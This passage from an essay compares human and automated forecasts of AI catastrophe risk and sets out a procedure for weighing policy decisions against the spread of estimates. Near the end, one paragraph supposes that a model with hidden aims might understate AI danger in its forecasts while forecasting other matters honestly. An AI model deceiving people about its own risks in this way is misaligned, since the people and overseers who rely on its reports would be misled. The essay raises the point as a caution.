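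Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. They think belief in AI's power leads people to become AI researchers, and that the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher number. They accept that estimates could also be too low, but set that aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. If they had to choose, they would trust the forecasting experts over the AI experts.

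They object to governments using the forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions, but they allow that forecasts may help companies and other private clients. A government has to explain such restrictions to the people they burden, and citing a skilled forecaster's estimate of 3% doesn't explain much.

The main reply is that a government can't avoid making an estimate. If a policy would certainly prevent a loss a hundred times greater than its cost, rejecting it makes sense only if the chance of the loss is below 1%. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) makes a similar point about the critics themselves, who say that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk and recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates". Hickman asks how large that increase would be and what the range is. Her questions are fair, though she has an interest in forecasting, since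 she worked for Metaculus when she wrote this and had previously worked for FRI.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their essay, replied that because the risk is uncertain, the policies should also do well if it is high. Testing policies only against low estimates of the risk would favour inaction, just as testing them only against high ones would favour drastic measures.

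Neither 0.38% nor 3% is reliable enough on its own to justify a major government restriction. But without the numbers, people would still make the same guesses, and those guesses would be harder to challenge. Hickman thinks the exact numbers matter less to policymakers than deciding how much risk they will accept and which warning signs to watch for. A client can make both decisions without settling which group is right.

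### A procedure for the client

The client can start by separating the premises, because no group has a track record that covers the whole argument. The table uses Carlsmith's first five steps and leaves the sixth, which is largely ethical, to the client.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Whose record is most relevant | Low | High | One client's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking systems are feasible by 2070 | AI specialists | 80% | 95% | 90% |
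| There are strong incentives to build them | Neither clearly | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Alignment is hard | Neither | 40% | 58% | 50% |
| Failures cause $1 trillion of damage | Neither clearly | 25% | 65% | 45% |
| Nearly everyone permanently loses power | Generalists on how institutions respond, specialists on what AI can do | 5% | 40% | 14% |
| All five | | 0.3% | 13% | 2.4% |

The low and high columns come from the panel's final medians and Carlsmith's 2021 estimates, except on feasibility. The feasibility range starts at the panel's 80% and goes up to 95%, because both groups underestimated AI's progress on tests.

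Next, the client gives each group weight on the steps where its record applies. For the last step, this client gives the panel three-quarters of the weight and Carlsmith one-quarter, for a combined estimate of 14%. Another client might reverse those weights if they think the systems' abilities will matter more than the political response. Writing the weight next to each step lets colleagues dispute it without revisiting the whole argument.

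The client then tests whether the decision changes anywhere in the range. A policy is worth its cost if it costs less than the probability of the loss times the size of the loss times the share of the risk the policy removes. Here are three invented policies for a client who values the loss at $1,000 trillion.

| Policy | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worthwhile if the risk is above | Decision between 0.3% and 13% |
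|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | Always adopt |
| Strict licensing | $500 billion | 1% | 5% | Depends on the estimate |
| A long worldwide halt | $20 trillion | 10% | 20% | Always reject |

How much weight to give generalists matters to this client only for the licensing policy. At the current estimate of 2.4%, the policy isn't worth adopting. For the estimate to reach 5% with the other steps unchanged, the chance of permanently losing power would have to rise from 14% to 29%, which would mean giving Carlsmith's figure for that step about 69% of the weight instead of 25%.

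The share of the risk that a policy removes is also a forecast, and a badly worded question can distort it. Governments are more likely to restrict AI when it already looks dangerous, so forecasters might give a higher risk in worlds with restrictions even if they think restrictions help. Karger and colleagues describe the same problem with mask mandates, which governments were more likely to impose when deaths were high. Their solution is to ask forecasters to assume that the policy takes effect immediately and nothing else changes at first, and to compare this with a forecast without the policy. The answer can be negative, so someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view can say how much they think a restriction would increase the risk.

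If the decision still depends on the weight chosen for one step, the client should spend the remaining budget on studying that step. In this example, a panel of political forecasters and AI specialists could study how governments would regain control after a trillion dollars of damage, and give its reasons along with its probabilities. That would help the client decide on licensing more than another estimate of the overall chance of catastrophe would.

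## Hiring people or using automated forecasters

Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's argument covered eleven forecasting questions and cost $231,000. In 2026 a client can put eleven questions to an automated forecaster, a language model with a search and reasoning procedure built around it, for under $100. The best of these systems now forecast short-range events about as well as very good human forecasters. Nobody has shown that they can do the same for AI catastrophes or events decades away.

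### From a question to a probability

The investment firm Bridgewater built one such system, which Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe in detail. It works in four steps:

1. Several copies of a language model, called agents, search the news separately. Each chooses its next search in light of what it has already found, then writes down its reasoning and a probability.
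2. A supervisor agent compares the reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs more searches to resolve them, for example by checking a fact or looking up a base rate.
3. The supervisor produces a single probability.
4. A statistical correction moves that probability away from 50%.

The system uses several agents because a single run is unreliable and might miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate. When Alur and colleagues asked a supervisor model to read all the forecasts and settle on one, its forecast was less accurate than a simple average because it gave outliers too much weight. The supervisor worked better when they asked it to resolve disagreements between the agents by running new searches.

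Developers apply the correction because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%. They may give 60% to an event whose true chance is 85%. The method, Platt scaling, multiplies the log odds by one number and adds another, both fitted to past forecasts and outcomes. It is a general form of extremizing, so it also pushes low probabilities lower. With a multiplier of 1.5 and nothing added, a forecast of 5% would become 1.2%, and 1% would become 0.1%. A client asking about a catastrophe should also request the uncorrected probability, because a correction learned from ordinary events could cut the estimate tenfold.

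The model's prompt also matters, so a client should ask to see it. In its standard prompt, Metaculus instructs its own test bots to state the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, and a scenario for each answer. It also tells them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible advice for predicting Tesla's quarterly deliveries, but on a question about AGI it amounts to the sceptics' position in the argument over history that divided FRI's two groups.

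### Cost and time

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026, Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It gave 7%, with an explanation and 212 sources, after a run that took five minutes and cost $8. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the question.

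Alexander says human panels cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* puts them at more than $10,000 and a week, but even $10,000 is over a thousand times what Alexander paid.

At about $8 a run, a client can test how much a question's wording affects the forecast. Three definitions of AGI with four deadlines each make twelve questions, and running each one ten times would cost about $960. The variation among the ten runs of a question shows how noisy the automated forecaster is. If the forecasts for two definitions differ by less than that variation, the difference may be noise. Human forecasters can't easily provide this check because they remember their first answers.

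### Results against people

Since 2024, Metaculus has compared teams of bots with teams of its Pro Forecasters on live questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the spring 2026 round, in which ten Pros and the bots answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots and chose the ten bots for the team by their results on other questions. The score comparing the teams is zero if they did equally well and negative if the bots did worse.

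| Round | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant lead for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) reports the newest result, which has a *p*-value of 0.935. That implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gap could be around 6 points in either direction. The bots have clearly caught up a lot since 2025, but it isn't possible to tell from the data which team is better now.

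Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Adding more bots didn't help the bot team, since all 274 together scored −12.08 in the summer. A client who wants to combine several systems should choose a few with good records.

These teams of bots reached near-parity sooner than a February projection by Metaculus (2026) might suggest. Metaculus projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027, but the projection covered major models running on the standard prompt, without the extra components that the best bot makers add.

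The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal competition open to people and bots. People took the top two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's bot came third. An AI won for the first time in the summer season, on 5 September, according to Hindustan Times, and other AIs finished second and fifth. In early July, Alexander had reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning that season. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.72, where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst. It is another underestimate of AI, though a single miss is weak evidence.

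One Cup doesn't prove much about the winner either. Another Preseen bot finished in the top ten on bot-only questions in the spring but was 40th partway through the summer Cup. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such successes to "exhibition results". The human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions run for about four months. The best-funded company also may not have the best system. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and he beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million.

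### ForecastBench and market prices

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench generates "dataset" questions automatically from records such as share prices, and takes "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI also became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

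The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, when FRI last collected them from superforecasters. FRI uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. It acknowledges that this method grows less reliable over time, and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and did little updating. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair because its own tournament showed that teamwork and updating improve accuracy. The company also cites the Pros' large lead at Metaculus, but results from the two 2026 rounds have since superseded that evidence.

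For a client with questions about AI, the most important criticism is that automated forecasters may be copying market prices. In an earlier ForecastBench analysis, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by 11 August reliably beat the market price, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, but neither had a proven advantage over the price.

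Bridgewater's results suggest that automated forecasters can add information that market prices lack. Alur and colleagues found that Bridgewater's system was less accurate than prices in busy markets, but that its forecasts combined with the prices were more accurate than the prices alone.

A client asking about human extinction has no comparable market price to use as a starting point, because nobody could collect on the bet. If an automated system gets much of its accuracy from market prices, its record will overstate how accurate it is without them. The client can ask the company for results from tests that blocked the system's search from returning market prices and other people's forecasts.

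### What the companies claim

Metaculus and FRI both score systems that other people built. Metaculus also hires out its Pros and offers an automated tool, so it has a commercial interest in both human and automated forecasting. Companies that sell automated forecasters have an interest in making their own products look good, so their evidence needs more checking.

Some of the evidence for automated forecasters comes from trading. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and Hindustan Times reported that FutureSearch's $100,000 Kalshi portfolio had gained 6% since June. Trading profits depend on speed and volume as well as judgment. Alexander notes that a bot can bet on hundreds of markets a week, far more than a person has time to research. People are also more likely to hear about the traders who won.

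Other claims rest on backtests, in which a system forecasts past events using only information from before they happened. An early example, the Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, reported 87.7% accuracy on 177 events, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. The margin of error was 1.4 points, twice the difference, so the result didn't show an advantage.

Backtests can also leak the answers. A search tool may return an article written after the event, or the outcome may be in the model's training data. Alur and colleagues checked their system for such leaks and ran a small live test, but their claim that it matches superforecasters relies on backtested questions. Even without leaks, backtests favor newer models. FutureSearch warns in its own evaluation that a model trained closer to the events has more background on the surrounding news and can search more precisely.

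A live test on questions that the companies didn't choose is much better evidence. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts and written reasons from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community. A client could run a similar comparison on a dozen questions that settle within months, for perhaps a hundred dollars per system. A dozen questions are too few to rank the systems, but reading the reasons would show whether a system misunderstands the subject.

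### Asking about AI's future

Alexander also asked two systems about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic verification of what data centres are doing. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. He had an "uh oh" moment, because his movement was spending a lot of money and effort on bringing about such a treaty. But he didn't defer to the forecasts, because he thought the question was unlike those the systems had been shown to forecast well. He also pointed out that AI experts had done better than superforecasters at predicting AI.

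Both reasons are respectable, but they would apply equally to a forecast of 40%. If Alexander would have welcomed that number, his real objection was to the forecast he got. He comes close to admitting this when he says it looks bad to reject the systems the first time they challenge his worldview.

The treaty in the question is also very specific. One that relied on human inspectors wouldn't count, so a forecast of 1% could be right even if some agreement to slow AI were fairly likely. And a funder needs to know how much its money would raise the chance, since a grant that raised it from 1% to 3% might be excellent value.

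Estimating that effect requires conditional forecasts, which have been a weakness of automated systems. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), Alexander says that FRI tested these systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The forecasting experts he spoke to there thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. Most questions about AI catastrophe are conditional, including all but the first of Carlsmith's premises, so good results on elections and oil prices may not carry over to them.

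Isolating a treaty's effects is even harder, because governments are more likely to sign one when AI already looks dangerous. One remedy is to forecast every combination of the relevant circumstances and then change only the treaty. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which would cost about $8,200 at $8 each. An automated system could make that many forecasts, though no human panel would. FRI is testing whether the answers are good with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position with one thing changed.

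Automated systems, like superforecasters, seem to underestimate AI. Alexander says that top human and AI forecasters have done so every year. As an example, he cites the 5% chance they gave in summer 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year. Some experts attribute the errors to a single run of bad luck, since different areas of AI tend to advance at the same time. Others suspect that starting from base rates works badly for forecasting AI. If they are right, a system that follows superforecasters' methods more closely could also repeat more of their mistakes.

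Automated forecasters' long-range accuracy is almost untested because competent ones haven't existed for long enough. Even so, getting a long-range forecast from one is very easy. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania and Metaculus's director of product used the company's new Autocast tool during a livestream to ask whether AI would kill 80% of humanity by 2100.

### When two systems agree

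FutureSearch and Preseen gave similar answers on both the treaty and the common cold. Their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent forecasters, because different companies' systems may use the same underlying models, those models learn from much of the same text, and the systems search the same web. If ten systems' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their forecasts leaves 82% of a single system's error variance.

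The shared text includes published forecasts about AI, so a system that gives 1% for a power-seeking catastrophe may partly be repeating Good Judgment's 1%. Blocking those pages from the search would only partly fix this, because they may also be in the model's training data. People aren't fully independent of AI either, since top forecasters already use it for research. A client who hires a panel to check an automated forecast should collect the panel's numbers before anyone sees the system's.

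When an automated system forecasts AI, the questions may concern the products or conduct of the company that trained its underlying model, and that company's training choices could influence the answers. In a worse case, a model with hidden aims of its own would have a reason to understate the danger, so a reassuring answer is weak evidence in the situation the client fears. None of the accuracy tests addresses this, because a model could forecast oil prices honestly and still mislead people about itself.

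### What people still add

A human panel can help the client work out what to ask. Alexander gives the example of halving the rate of colds, which could mean fewer colds in total or fewer people catching one. Automated systems can draft questions too, and Mantic's co-founder says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced ones now write their own questions. But a well-formed question can still be useless to the client, so someone has to know, for example, that a treaty with inspectors would serve the funder just as well.

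People are also better at explaining why they disagree. An automated system can list reasons for its answer, but its supervisor usually combines several agents' views into one number, so a client should ask for each agent's forecast and reasoning. Even then, the agents may be copies of the same model that disagree only because they found different articles. FRI's sceptics and concerned participants disagreed much more deeply, because they weighed the same evidence differently.

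Telling a model to play one of those roles doesn't yet solve this. Experts at FRI told Alexander that a system instructed to forecast as though it expected very rapid progress simply gives higher numbers on every AI question, without working out what that view implies. A concerned specialist can explain why a particular warning sign would matter, and a sceptic can question the explanation.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for using superforecasters and AI together. That conclusion suits the company's business, but it also makes sense because automated forecasts cost less than human ones. A client with $20,000 could spend the first $1,000 on automated forecasts of every step and wording, and the rest on a human panel for the few steps the decision depends on.
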